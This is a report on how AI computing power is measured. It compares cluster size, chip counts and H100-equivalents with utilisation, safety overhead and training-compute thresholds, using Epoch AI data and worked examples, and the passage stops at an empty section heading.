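# Measuring AI power: the size of compute clusters and the compute needed to run systems safely

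## What cluster size and safe-execution compute measure

In artificial intelligence (AI), "compute" usually means both the computing operations that a system performs and the hardware that performs them. Large AI models need enormous amounts of compute, first while a developer builds them and then every time somebody uses them. Governments, analysts and forecasters therefore often judge a country's or company's strength in AI by the number of chips or megawatts of data centre it has. Critics object that hardware is only an input. Two owners of identical machines can get very different amounts of useful work out of them, and an owner who takes care over safety uses operations on safety that might have gone into more work.

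*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the case for size by arguing that the countries hosting the present wave of data-centre construction will shape who controls AI, what values it contains and how people use it. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) sides with the critics. It disputes the belief in US security policy that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on the compute used to build it, but its explanation of what went wrong applies more widely. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials never settled which harm they wanted to prevent, and that the amount of compute gradually became the objective because they could count it.

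The alternative measure has no agreed name. "Compute needed for safe execution" describes it adequately, but no official index appears to use the phrase. Estimating it requires combining partial measurements of chips, electricity, software and safeguards.

### The basic terms

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures speed, the number of such operations a machine performs per second. The abbreviations are easy to confuse, and the white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) writes FLOP for the amount and FLOPS for the speed. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays from 2021, compares the amount to a distance, because the time a journey takes also depends on the vehicle. The figures that the white paper finds in regulatory proposals include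 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a large machine and 10²⁵ FLOP for a large model. At full speed, that machine would perform 10²⁵ operations in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours; at 40 per cent of full speed, it would need nearly three days.

A cluster is a group of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more loosely, for any compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. The most powerful AI cluster in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), it had 200,000 chips and hardware worth an estimated $7 billion, and it needed about 300 megawatts (MW) of electricity, as much as 250,000 households. The same study found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months.

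Training sets a model's internal numbers, its weights, by running it over a large body of data. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question somebody types. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but there are a great many answers, and Sastry and colleagues conclude that most AI compute goes into inference. They cite estimates of 90 per cent from Amazon's cloud business, 80 to 90 per cent from the chip designer Nvidia and 60 per cent from Google. The exact shares are uncertain because these are the companies' own estimates, all from before ChatGPT, and Google's refers to energy while Amazon's refers to workload. Still, all three are above half, which matters here because safe execution mostly concerns inference.

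A model's capability is which tasks it can complete and how reliably. Compute is one input to capability, alongside data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through compute, accept that compute alone does not determine capability.

"Power" in this debate can mean electrical power, measured in watts, or influence, the ability to shape what other people and states do. AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) uses the second sense when it argues that compute expands the economic and political power of the firms with access to it. How hardware produces influence is not obvious. In an August 2026 interview in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46*, Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, divided the contest between the United States and China into four parts: who has the most capable models, how widely businesses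 adopt them, whose technology spreads abroad, and how well each society withstands the disruption. He thinks compute will be central because running models at scale takes a great many devices that turn electricity into text, however efficient the models become. This is a good argument that compute matters for adoption and exports, but a weak one that it helps a society withstand disruption, since a large cluster might just as easily add to the disruption.

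### Stocks, flows and ratios

Installed compute is a stock. It is the peak FLOP/s of all the chips that an owner or a country has on a given date, whether or not anyone is using them. Peak FLOP/s is a rating, like a car's top speed, although "per second" can suggest work in progress. The corresponding flow is the work the machines actually do each second. Work per joule is the ratio of work done to energy used (a joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second), and it doesn't measure how large the operation is.

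Most published comparisons use the stock. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025), for instance, takes the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and adds up the reported peak speeds by country. The resulting series covers 56 countries over more than thirty years, which no measure of useful work could match, but its totals combine unlike systems. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) reports facilities and commitments individually and gives no national sum, on the ground that a national supercomputer is not equivalent to a private training cluster. The result also depends on the unit. Faster, Please! quotes Fedasiuk as saying that one gets different numbers by counting chips, the electricity they will draw, or the performance they can reach.

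Utilisation, the share of peak FLOP/s that goes into useful work, connects the stock to the flow. It is always below one, and *Transformative AI and Compute* explains why with a simple model of a computer. Logic does the arithmetic, memory holds the numbers, and an interconnect carries numbers between them. When the interconnect is too slow, the logic sits idle, which the peak figure on the data sheet does not account for. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* (Shafiq and Biewer, 2026) puts typical utilisation at 35 to 50 per cent for well-tuned work and as low as 10 to 20 per cent for the rest. On those figures, two clusters with the same rating can differ fivefold in how much useful work they do.

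### From electricity to safe tasks

The following identity shows the links of the chain in order. It was created for this report, and no agency or company is known to publish it as an index.

safe tasks per second = P × η × u ÷ (c × (1 + s))

P is electrical power in watts. η (eta) is the hardware's peak efficiency in FLOP per joule, or equivalently FLOP/s per watt, the measure engineers usually use. P × η is the cluster's peak speed, and multiplying by the utilisation u gives its useful speed. In the denominator, c is the FLOP used per successfully completed task, and s is the safety overhead, which is the extra compute used by safeguards as a share of the compute for the task itself. Safeguards might include a filter that screens requests or a second model that checks the first one's output. If they use a quarter as much compute as the task, s is 0.25 and each completed task uses 1.25 ×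 c FLOP in total.

Mistakes are possible even with P and η, which look easy to measure. P should include only electricity that has reached the chips, because a cluster still waiting for its grid connection completes no tasks, even if it appears in a government's plans. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that starting up a year late costs a typical 100 MW data centre in the United States about $550 million over its life, more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. P and η must also refer to the same equipment. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100 chips draw more than 25 MW before counting networking, storage and cooling, based on Nvidia's figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a box of eight. If P comes from the data centre's electricity meter, η must be the chips' operations divided by all the energy the meter records.

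Suppose that one attempt at a task takes f FLOP and succeeds with probability p. Then c = f ÷ p, because failed attempts use compute too. An attempt that takes 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and works one time in five gives a c of 10¹⁷. A better model may use twice as much compute per attempt, 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, but work four times in five, which lowers c to 5 × 10¹⁶. If a model never succeeds, c is infinite, whatever the size of the cluster behind it. c can also be tiny. Gupta and Reddie point out that the Ukrainian military runs models with only millions of parameters (adjustable weights) at scale, on small Nvidia boards roughly fourteen times less powerful than one of the company's H200 data-centre chips. Their example does not carry over to a general assistant that has to write software or answer legal questions, but a count of large clusters would miss these specialised systems entirely.

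In the invented example below, operators A and B both have hardware with an efficiency of η = 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. In the last column, B's safeguards need more compute, and everything else stays the same.

| | A | B | B with costlier safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical power, P | 1,000 MW | 400 MW | 400 MW |
| Peak speed, P × η | 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Utilisation, u | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
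| Useful speed, P × η × u | 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| FLOP per completed task, c | 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Safety overhead, s | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Safe tasks per second | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Safe tasks per megajoule | 1.2 | 4 | 2.5 |

A has two and a half times B's installed compute, so it ranks first by cluster size, but B completes a third more tasks. If B's safeguards grew to use as much compute as its tasks (s = 1), its output would fall to 1,000 tasks a second, below A's. The two are level when B's overhead is about 0.67. A could also match B's original 1,600 without adding chips by raising its utilisation from 0.3 to 0.4. B completes more tasks per unit of energy than A at both its original overhead and s = 1, even though its total output is lower in the second case. Neither installed compute nor tasks per unit of energy can therefore substitute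 for a measure of total output.

Such a comparison is fair only if both operators do the same kind of task and reach the same level of safety. The second condition is harder to meet. An operator with no safeguards has s = 0, so a careless reader of the formula would rank it first for "safe" tasks. The overhead has to be the compute needed to reach a fixed safety standard, and there is no generally agreed standard. The formula also leaves out training. A cluster that spends the month training a new model completes no customer tasks in that month, although the new model may lower c afterwards.

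### Why policymakers count hardware

Policy came to focus on megawatts, despite the many factors that affect how much finished work a megawatt produces, partly because compute had a good record as a predictor. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's error on its training objective (for a language model, guessing the next word) falls smoothly as its size, data and training compute grow. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used for notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. They add that performance on particular tasks is much less predictable than error on the training objective.

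The other reason is practical. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute gives governments a convenient way to regulate AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few suppliers make it.

Large clusters are detectable because they fill industrial buildings and use about as much electricity as a town. But an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and one cannot tell from a satellite picture of the roof whether a data centre is running AI or the other work that most data centres do.

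Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and that two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Data and algorithms are different because anyone can copy them once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. The chip supply chain is also highly concentrated. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A government with influence over either firm can affect everyone's supply, which makes export controls on chips possible. Sastry and colleagues caution that these market conditions could change.

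Quantifiability bears most directly on the dispute, and their claim about it needs a qualification. Compute, they write, "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". Chips can be counted and each has a published speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for talent. But only P and η are easy to measure. *Transformative AI and Compute* also describes compute as the most quantifiable input to AI, yet the series' appendix recommends that analysts adjust hardware performance for utilisation, because the data sheet gives only the peak. An outsider can estimate a cluster's peak speed from its chips and electricity supply, but would need the operator's records to learn u, c and s.

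## How cluster size is counted and how much of it is used

No government or company publishes a complete register of AI hardware, so figures for the size of a cluster are usually based on estimates. These often come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps two public databases, one of clusters and one of whole data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes how the researchers compiled the cluster database.

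### How Epoch AI finds clusters

To build the list of clusters, the researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "GPU cluster" (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip), covering January 2019 to March 2025 in twelve-day periods. The searches led to more than 20,000 websites. A language model extracted the names of machines and any chip counts, and the researchers checked the roughly 2,500 candidates left after removing duplicates by hand. They also went through the Top500, where many entries give the number of processor cores on the AI chips but not the number of chips. Dividing the number of cores by the cores per chip gives the chip count. Two analysts also searched in Chinese, but the researchers keep the details of that search private because some Chinese web pages cited in earlier reports later lost their contents or turned into malware.

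A machine qualifies if its AI chips are on one campus and, on the day it opens, it is at least 1 per cent as fast as the leading AI machine. The campus rule is a compromise. Counting single buildings would split up machines whose buildings share a fast network. Counting any set of chips that can train a large model together would be closer to what people want to know, but it would require details of network design that owners almost never publish.

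The resulting list covers an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, a figure the researchers got by comparing their totals with public estimates of chip production and of large companies' stocks. Coverage is very uneven. The list includes between a fifth and just over a third of all H100s and H200s, less than 4 per cent of Google's own chips (TPUs), and none of the H20s that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It includes 43 per cent of Meta's hardware but none of Apple's. Nvidia's customers have reasons to publicise a new machine, whereas Google mostly uses its chips in-house and gains little by describing them. Totals drawn from the list therefore depend partly on which companies publicise their hardware. The growth rates of the largest machines are more reliable, since companies tend to announce their largest, although the list has a matching machine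 for only about half of the 25 largest training runs.

Those growth rates come from the 57 machines that were among the world's ten fastest when they opened between 2019 and early 2025. Speed grew 2.5-fold a year, with more chips and better chips each contributing a factor of 1.6. Each year, power needs doubled, hardware cost rose 1.9-fold and FLOP/s per watt rose 1.34-fold. How much the leading machine grew over the period depends heavily on the unit used. Summit, a US government machine that led in 2019, had 27,648 chips and needed 13 MW. Colossus, which led in March 2025, had seven times as many chips as Summit, needed 23 times as much power and was more than 50 times as fast.

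For the data-centre list, the researchers start from company announcements, news reports and other databases, and then study each site with satellite images, building permits and occasionally drone or thermal pictures. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that AI hardware runs so hot that its cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, so a row of giant chillers beside a building is a good sign of AI hardware inside. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) describes two ways to estimate a site's IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment alone. Analysts can infer it from the visible cooling equipment or, if they know the type and number of chips, multiply the count by the power that each chip's server draws. They trust the second method more but can rarely get the chip count. They say that about 80 per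 cent of their estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

### From chips to megawatts and back

The power formula for clusters is a simple product, set out in Epoch AI's *Estimation*:

peak power = power rating of one chip × number of chips × 1.82 × PUE

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. The 1.82 multiplier accounts for the server's other hardware, such as ordinary processors, switches and storage. It comes from Nvidia's 10.2-kilowatt server, in which eight H100s account for 5.6 kilowatts (10.2 ÷ 5.6 = 1.82). Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total electricity a data centre takes in divided by the amount that reaches the computers, so it accounts for cooling and power-conversion losses. It averaged 1.14 at specialised AI facilities in 2023, and the researchers use 1.10 for 2025.

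These multipliers are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses 2.03, while the current formula uses 1.82. For Colossus, with 200,000 chips at 700 watts each and a PUE of 1.10, the older multiplier gives 313 MW and the newer one 280 MW. The newer one is probably a little low for a large cluster, because a server's power rating excludes the equipment between servers. *From Chips to Grids*, a May 2026 study by the European think tank interface, estimates that this equipment adds about 14 per cent to server power, which would raise the multiplier from 1.82 to 2.07.

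The formula can also be used to estimate the number of chips from a cluster's power. In its ranking of 6 November 2026, Epoch AI put the IT power of Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, at 946 MW. IT power already excludes cooling, so PUE isn't needed, and each H100 needs 700 × 1.82 = 1,274 watts. Dividing 946 MW by 1,274 watts gives about 740,000 H100s, or about 666,000 with the older multiplier.

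Colossus 2 uses chips newer than the H100, which perform more operations on the same electricity. To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI converts each site's total peak speed into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100e as the peak performance of one H100. The table below lists the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database at the end of November 2026. The last column is the ratio of the two before it.

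| Site | Owner | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,209 |

New Carlisle is second by electricity and third by computing speed. It uses Amazon's own chips and gets 789 H100e per megawatt, almost the same as a site full of H100s would (785, by the formula above). Abilene gets about 50% more per megawatt than New Carlisle. The Meta and Microsoft sites differ by 40 MW in power but have nearly the same computing speed.

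The order at the top is also uncertain. In its ranking of 6 November, Epoch AI still had Colossus 2 in second place at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. The gap was about 10 per cent, far smaller than the margin of error on either figure. The long-run growth is much clearer than the order. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest site by computing speed stood at 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and has doubled every seven months since. This is faster than the nine-month doubling time found for clusters between 2019 and 2025, although the two are not quite comparable, since the first tracks successive record-holders and the second is a trend through the top ten.

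Data centres also normally draw less power than their capacity. The 99 in the database have a combined IT capacity of 15.7 GW, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

### Counting chips or counting FLOP/s

A chip count is the easiest figure to find in a press release, but it can mislead badly because chips differ in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of revisions to the database, has a November 2026 entry for a site that Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The entry lists about 112,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips but only 81,000 H100e, on 170 MW, so each chip is worth about 0.7 of an H100 on average. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's, at a time when its electrical capacity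 was 18 per cent of Colossus 2's.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, thinks that using more chips can make up for this kind of weakness. He argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that China already has enough compute to build the most advanced AI. China makes 60 per cent or more of the world's "mainstream" chips, he said, and AI is a parallel computing problem, meaning that many chips can work on parts of it at once. If each chip is slow, a country with cheap electricity can use four or ten times as many. Huang may be right, but he has an interest in the matter, since US export controls limit what Nvidia can sell in China, and there is less reason to keep them if they cannot hold China back.

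ChinaTalk, the newsletter that quoted him, disagreed in *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. The 60 per cent figure is the easier of his claims to rebut, because it counts mainstream chips, which go into cars, washing machines and industrial motors. ChinaTalk estimates that one of Nvidia's recent B200 chips does about 20,000 times as many operations a second as a typical car's microcontroller, so a country would need two billion of the small chips to match 100,000 B200s. The estimate is rough, because the published speeds refer to different number formats and ChinaTalk had to divide one of them by four. But even if it were wrong by a factor of several, the number of chips would still be a poor measure of AI computing power. Only about a million of the chips that China makes are relevant to AI.

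The better version of Huang's argument assumes that the many weak chips are AI chips. ChinaTalk responds by imagining two countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. "Nvidiana" has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, concentrated in a handful of data centres. "Huaweiopolis" has 7 million, of which perhaps 50,000 are of the newest kind and nearly 6.5 million are older or weaker. ChinaTalk argues that, despite the equal totals, only Nvidiana can train and run the next generation of leading models, because newer chips can use shorter number formats, have faster memory, and need to exchange less data with one another.

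The example shows the limits of both chip counts and FLOP/s, though ChinaTalk still calls FLOP/s "perhaps our best metric of comparison for now". Its point about memory is weaker than it looks. ChinaTalk gives the B200 a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second (TB/s), 2.5 times the 3.2 TB/s of Huawei's best Ascend chip, the 910C. But the two countries in the example have equal FLOP/s, and a B200 is worth at least two H100s while an Ascend is worth about 0.7. Huaweiopolis therefore needs roughly three Ascends for every B200, and three Ascends have more total memory bandwidth than one B200, although their memory is split among three processors. The case against Huaweiopolis rests mainly on the network, along with the number formats and the extra cost and electricity of running so many chips.

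The dispute has already affected legislation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, first proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10 per cent of America's. ChinaTalk reports that his later bill, the SCALE Act, drops that cap and regulates individual chips instead, allowing exports of chips up to 10 per cent faster than the best China can make at scale. A limit on individual chips is easier to check because officials can compare a chip with its data sheet, while nobody can check a national total with much confidence.

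### What peak speed leaves out

Halving the number of bits in the numbers a chip handles roughly doubles its operations per second, so a FLOP/s figure is hard to interpret without the number format. The Top500 ranks machines on a test with 64-bit numbers, while AI work mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives the example of Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku, which score 5.6 × 10¹⁷ and 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on that test. With 8-bit numbers, Eagle is almost seven times as fast as Fugaku, because Eagle has AI chips and Fugaku has none.

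H100-equivalents depend on a similar convention. The researchers take each chip's speed in the shortest format it supports, down to 8 bits, and divide it by the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but has no 8-bit mode therefore counts as half an H100. The American machines in the dataset have 4.8 times the computing power of the Chinese ones when measured in 16-bit FLOP/s, and 7.7 times when measured in H100-equivalents. The first figure is more relevant to owners who train with 16-bit numbers, and the second to those who train with 8-bit numbers. The convention also ignores the newest chips' 4-bit mode, which doubles their speed again for work that tolerates it. US export controls avoid part of the difficulty by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, which gives about the same result in every format.

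Memory speed matters most for inference. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch billions of weights from memory but does only a little arithmetic with each, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Nvidia's H20, which was slowed down to comply with export rules, has one seventh of the H100's peak FLOP/s but fast memory, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found the two chips comparable on some inference work. Counting peak FLOP/s would undervalue H20s about sevenfold for that work. The paper recommends measuring training capacity in FLOP/s and inference capacity by memory bandwidth, in bytes per second.

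Even memory bandwidth is a poor measure for some chip designs. The usual figure covers only memory stacked beside the processor. The American firm Groq puts the memory on the processor itself, so its chip scores zero even though it moves data at 150 TB/s, nearly twenty times the rate of a B200.

How an operator arranges the chips also affects how much work a cluster does. An AI system answers a request in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic, and then writes the answer, which takes a lot of memory traffic but relatively little arithmetic. In an ordinary cluster, every chip does both stages and is badly suited to one of them. Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, announced in September 2025, uses one kind of chip for reading and another for writing. The operator gets more answers from the same peak FLOP/s and bandwidth, so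 a database of peak figures would not show the gain.

The last hardware limit is networking. ChinaTalk calculates that the chips in a box of eight B200s can read from their own memories at 64 TB/s in total but exchange data with one another at only 14.4 TB/s. Jobs that need more chips spend a larger share of their time exchanging data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* includes machines with doubtful networks in its list because an owner can usually replace a poor network for 10 to 20 per cent of the machine's cost. Poor software is harder to fix with money. AMD's MI300X chip is faster than the H100 on paper, but the analysis firm SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large training runs because its software was worse.

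Critics of peak FLOP/s have proposed replacing the single trend line with a separate model for each family of chips, based on what limits that family, such as the network and software for GPUs or the small capacity of on-chip memory for designs like Groq's. This would describe the hardware better and would be valuable to forecasters once GPUs stop dominating, but they would lose the main attraction of FLOP/s, which is that they can be added up. As long as most AI chips are GPUs or close relatives, reporting memory bandwidth alongside peak speed and its number format would be a smaller change that removes many of the errors above.

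### How busy the chips are

Utilisation, the link between a cluster's peak speed and its useful work, is the product of two shares:

u = b × m

Here b is the share of chip-hours in which the chips are assigned a job, and m is the share of peak speed they reach during those hours. An H100's peak is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. If one owner has 740,000 H100s, keeps them busy half the time (b = 0.5) and gets 40 per cent of peak speed from the busy ones (m = 0.4), then u is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the cluster does 1.5 × 10²⁰ useful FLOP/s. If another owner has 400,000 H100s, keeps them busy 90 per cent of the time and gets 45 per cent of peak speed, then u is 0.405, and the cluster does 1.6 × 10²⁰ useful FLOP/s, slightly more than the first with little more than half the chips.

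People often confuse b with u, and published percentages don't always make clear which is meant. interface reports that the best-run training clusters reach about 90 per cent utilisation for long periods, and that commercial deployments average 30 to 70 per cent. It describes utilisation as a share of the chips' theoretical capacity. But Meta reported only 38 to 43 per cent of peak speed when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes 40 per cent for large training runs in general. These figures can't all be shares of peak speed. The 90 per cent most likely comes from monitoring software, which commonly counts a chip as busy whenever any program is running on it, even one that is waiting for data. If so, it is close to b, and treating it as u would overstate the second owner's output more than twofold.

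In training, chips wait mostly for data and for each other. interface collects measurements from several studies. In some systems, loading and preparing the data takes up to 65 per cent of the time for each pass through it. Large runs also divide a model into stages on different chips, and a chip that has finished its stage waits for the next one, which can take up 15 to 30 per cent of chip time. Exchanging updates takes 14 to 32 per cent of chip-hours, and the chips do no useful arithmetic during that time. These figures come from different systems, so they cannot be added to give a total for any one cluster.

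Demand for inference varies, and an operator needs enough chips for the busiest hour. The same study cites findings that requests are three times as frequent at the peak as at quiet times for chatbots, and more than thirty times as frequent for coding assistants. If demand rose and fell evenly between those extremes, chips bought for the peak would be busy two thirds of the time for a chatbot and about half the time for a coding assistant. Operators can fill the quiet periods with work that isn't urgent. According to interface, some have raised utilisation from under 30 per cent to over 70 per cent by lending idle reserved chips to other jobs, which more than doubles the use they get from the same cluster.

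An outsider cannot infer utilisation from electricity use, because idle chips also draw power. interface compares two 300 MW clusters, one at 85 per cent utilisation and one at 40. They need the same grid connection, but the first does about twice the work. interface also argues that a facility with 100,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation would still draw nearly its full power. That may be too strong, because by its own figures an eight-chip server draws 7 to 8 kilowatts in training and 4 to 6 in inference, so power use falls when the work is lighter. But it falls by less than the work does, so an estimate of output based on electricity use would still be too high.

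interface wrote its study with European policy in mind. The European Union plans up to five AI "gigafactories", partly with public money, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The study expects many small customers to share them, because Europe has only one developer of leading models, Mistral, and Mistral has made its own arrangements for hardware. An industry estimate for shared clusters of this kind is 35 to 45 per cent utilisation. Public funders and other investors also expect guaranteed access in return for their money, and an agency that may call on its chips at any moment cannot have another customer's job running on them. interface calls this the "self-hosting trap".

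EU rules would not reveal the problem. Operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts must report 18 indicators a year, on matters such as energy, water and waste heat. None measures how much of the computing capacity does useful work. interface wants the gigafactories to report utilisation and eventually to meet minimum targets. Reporting is a good idea if the rules define utilisation. Otherwise, an operator could report b where a regulator expects u. Targets are riskier, because a target for b alone would reward an operator for running pointless jobs.

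### Idle data centres in China

A country's total would overstate its useful compute in the same way if much of its hardware sat idle. Since 2025, journalists have reported that this is happening in China, describing newly built AI data centres with few customers. Their reports are plausible, but there does not seem to be an audited national figure for the share of Chinese AI chips in use, so it is hard to say how much to correct the totals.

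"Idle" can also mean several things. A finished building without chips adds nothing to installed compute, so a careful count already excludes it. Installed chips without customers lower b. Every country has chips that wait between jobs or work slowly because of poor software. According to interface, data centres of all kinds in Europe use on average only 44 per cent of their contracted grid capacity, so low use is not unique to China.

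These cases are hard to tell apart in Chinese announcements. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that the announcements often omit the type and number of chips or the number format, that some add up several campuses in one computing zone, and that others give only the number of server racks. China also stopped submitting machines to the Top500 in 2022. Suppose a zone announces a certain speed and a journalist finds half of its halls dark. If the announced figure includes the dark halls, it needs halving, but if those halls are room for later growth, it needs no correction. A percentage of idle capacity can therefore be applied to a national total only when it is clear what it is a percentage of.

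### Whether one large cluster still matters

Rankings of the largest site are relevant mainly to training, where thousands of chips must stay synchronised while they work on one model. This has always been the argument for building a single giant site. Inference gains little from having the chips in one place, because separate requests can go to separate data centres.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* tests that argument with a deliberately extreme case, a training run that needs 10 GW. Epoch picked 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and imagined a data centre beside each one, all joined by a 4,800 km ring of optical fibre. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days at 30 per cent of peak speed.

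The method is data parallelism, in which every site holds a copy of the model. At each training step, the sites split a batch of data, and each calculates how its share would change the weights. The sites then combine these changes and update every copy. They communicate only to exchange the changes at the end of each step, so the method works if the exchange is short compared with the step.

In the example, a model with 72 trillion parameters is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.1 billion. This takes 1.8 million steps, each of which must last about 4.8 seconds for the run to take 100 days. The researchers allow a quarter of a second for each exchange, which would add at most five days to the run. Light takes 24 milliseconds of that to travel round the ring. Sending the data in the remaining time requires links of 6 petabits a second, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic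 cable. Even so, the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

interface gives a much shorter limit. Citing SemiAnalysis, it reports that training in lockstep across several sites works best when they are at most 100 km apart, and that over longer distances developers turn to methods in which the sites do not all update at the same moment. The two positions differ mainly about how often the sites have to exchange data. A delay of 24 milliseconds is serious if they do so many times a second and trivial if they do so every five seconds. The five seconds depend on the very large batch, which the researchers extrapolated from experiments on much smaller runs. DeepSeek's V3 model, by comparison, used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If batches above 110 million tokens turned out to bring no benefit, each step would take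 about half a second, and a quarter-second exchange could lengthen the run by half. The conclusion is therefore less secure than the low price of the fibre makes it look.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring data centres, and Nvidia has tested training a model of 340 billion parameters between two sites 1,000 km apart. Both efforts were much smaller than a 10 GW run across 23 sites. Epoch AI itself expects companies to build the largest single sites they can find power for and to spread out only when they must, because a distributed run has more points of failure and needs permits in many places. Some future training methods might also need more communication than long-distance links can provide. Epoch AI guessed in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that single-site training would remain the norm for another two years, since the sites were growing fast enough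 for the largest runs.

A single large cluster is still the simplest place to do the largest training run, but its size is a poor guide to what its owner can do. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company machines consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs required, so the size of a single machine did not limit those runs. The largest site also does not necessarily serve only one developer. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2, and Anthropic as the user of Amazon's New Carlisle. To judge how large a model a developer could train, one would want to know the total compute it can use at all its sites, owned or rented, and the speed of the links between them. Existing databases give partial information about total compute and almost none about link speed.

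## Training compute as a legal test of a model's capability

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most capable AI models need a way to identify them, preferably before release. Most have chosen training compute, the total FLOP a developer uses to train a model. The size of the cluster does not matter directly, because a cluster running for a year can do as much training as one twelve times as fast running for a month.

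### Estimating the figure

For a language model, a short formula gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training run, and 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Two of these operations are used to predict the next token, as the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total. About four more are used in the backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error.

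Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 37% below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. The developer would cross the threshold by training the same model on 24 trillion tokens, or by training one with 112 billion parameters on the original data.

For a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should include only the parameters used per token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting all 600 billion parameters would give 5.4 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

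The other method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they reach. One Nvidia A100, an older chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed (Heim and Koessler 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The 70-billion-parameter model would take 16,000 H100s about eleven days at 40 per cent of peak. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, outside experts Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers report both estimates, because a large gap between them would suggest a mistake or a false declaration.

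### The thresholds and their present state

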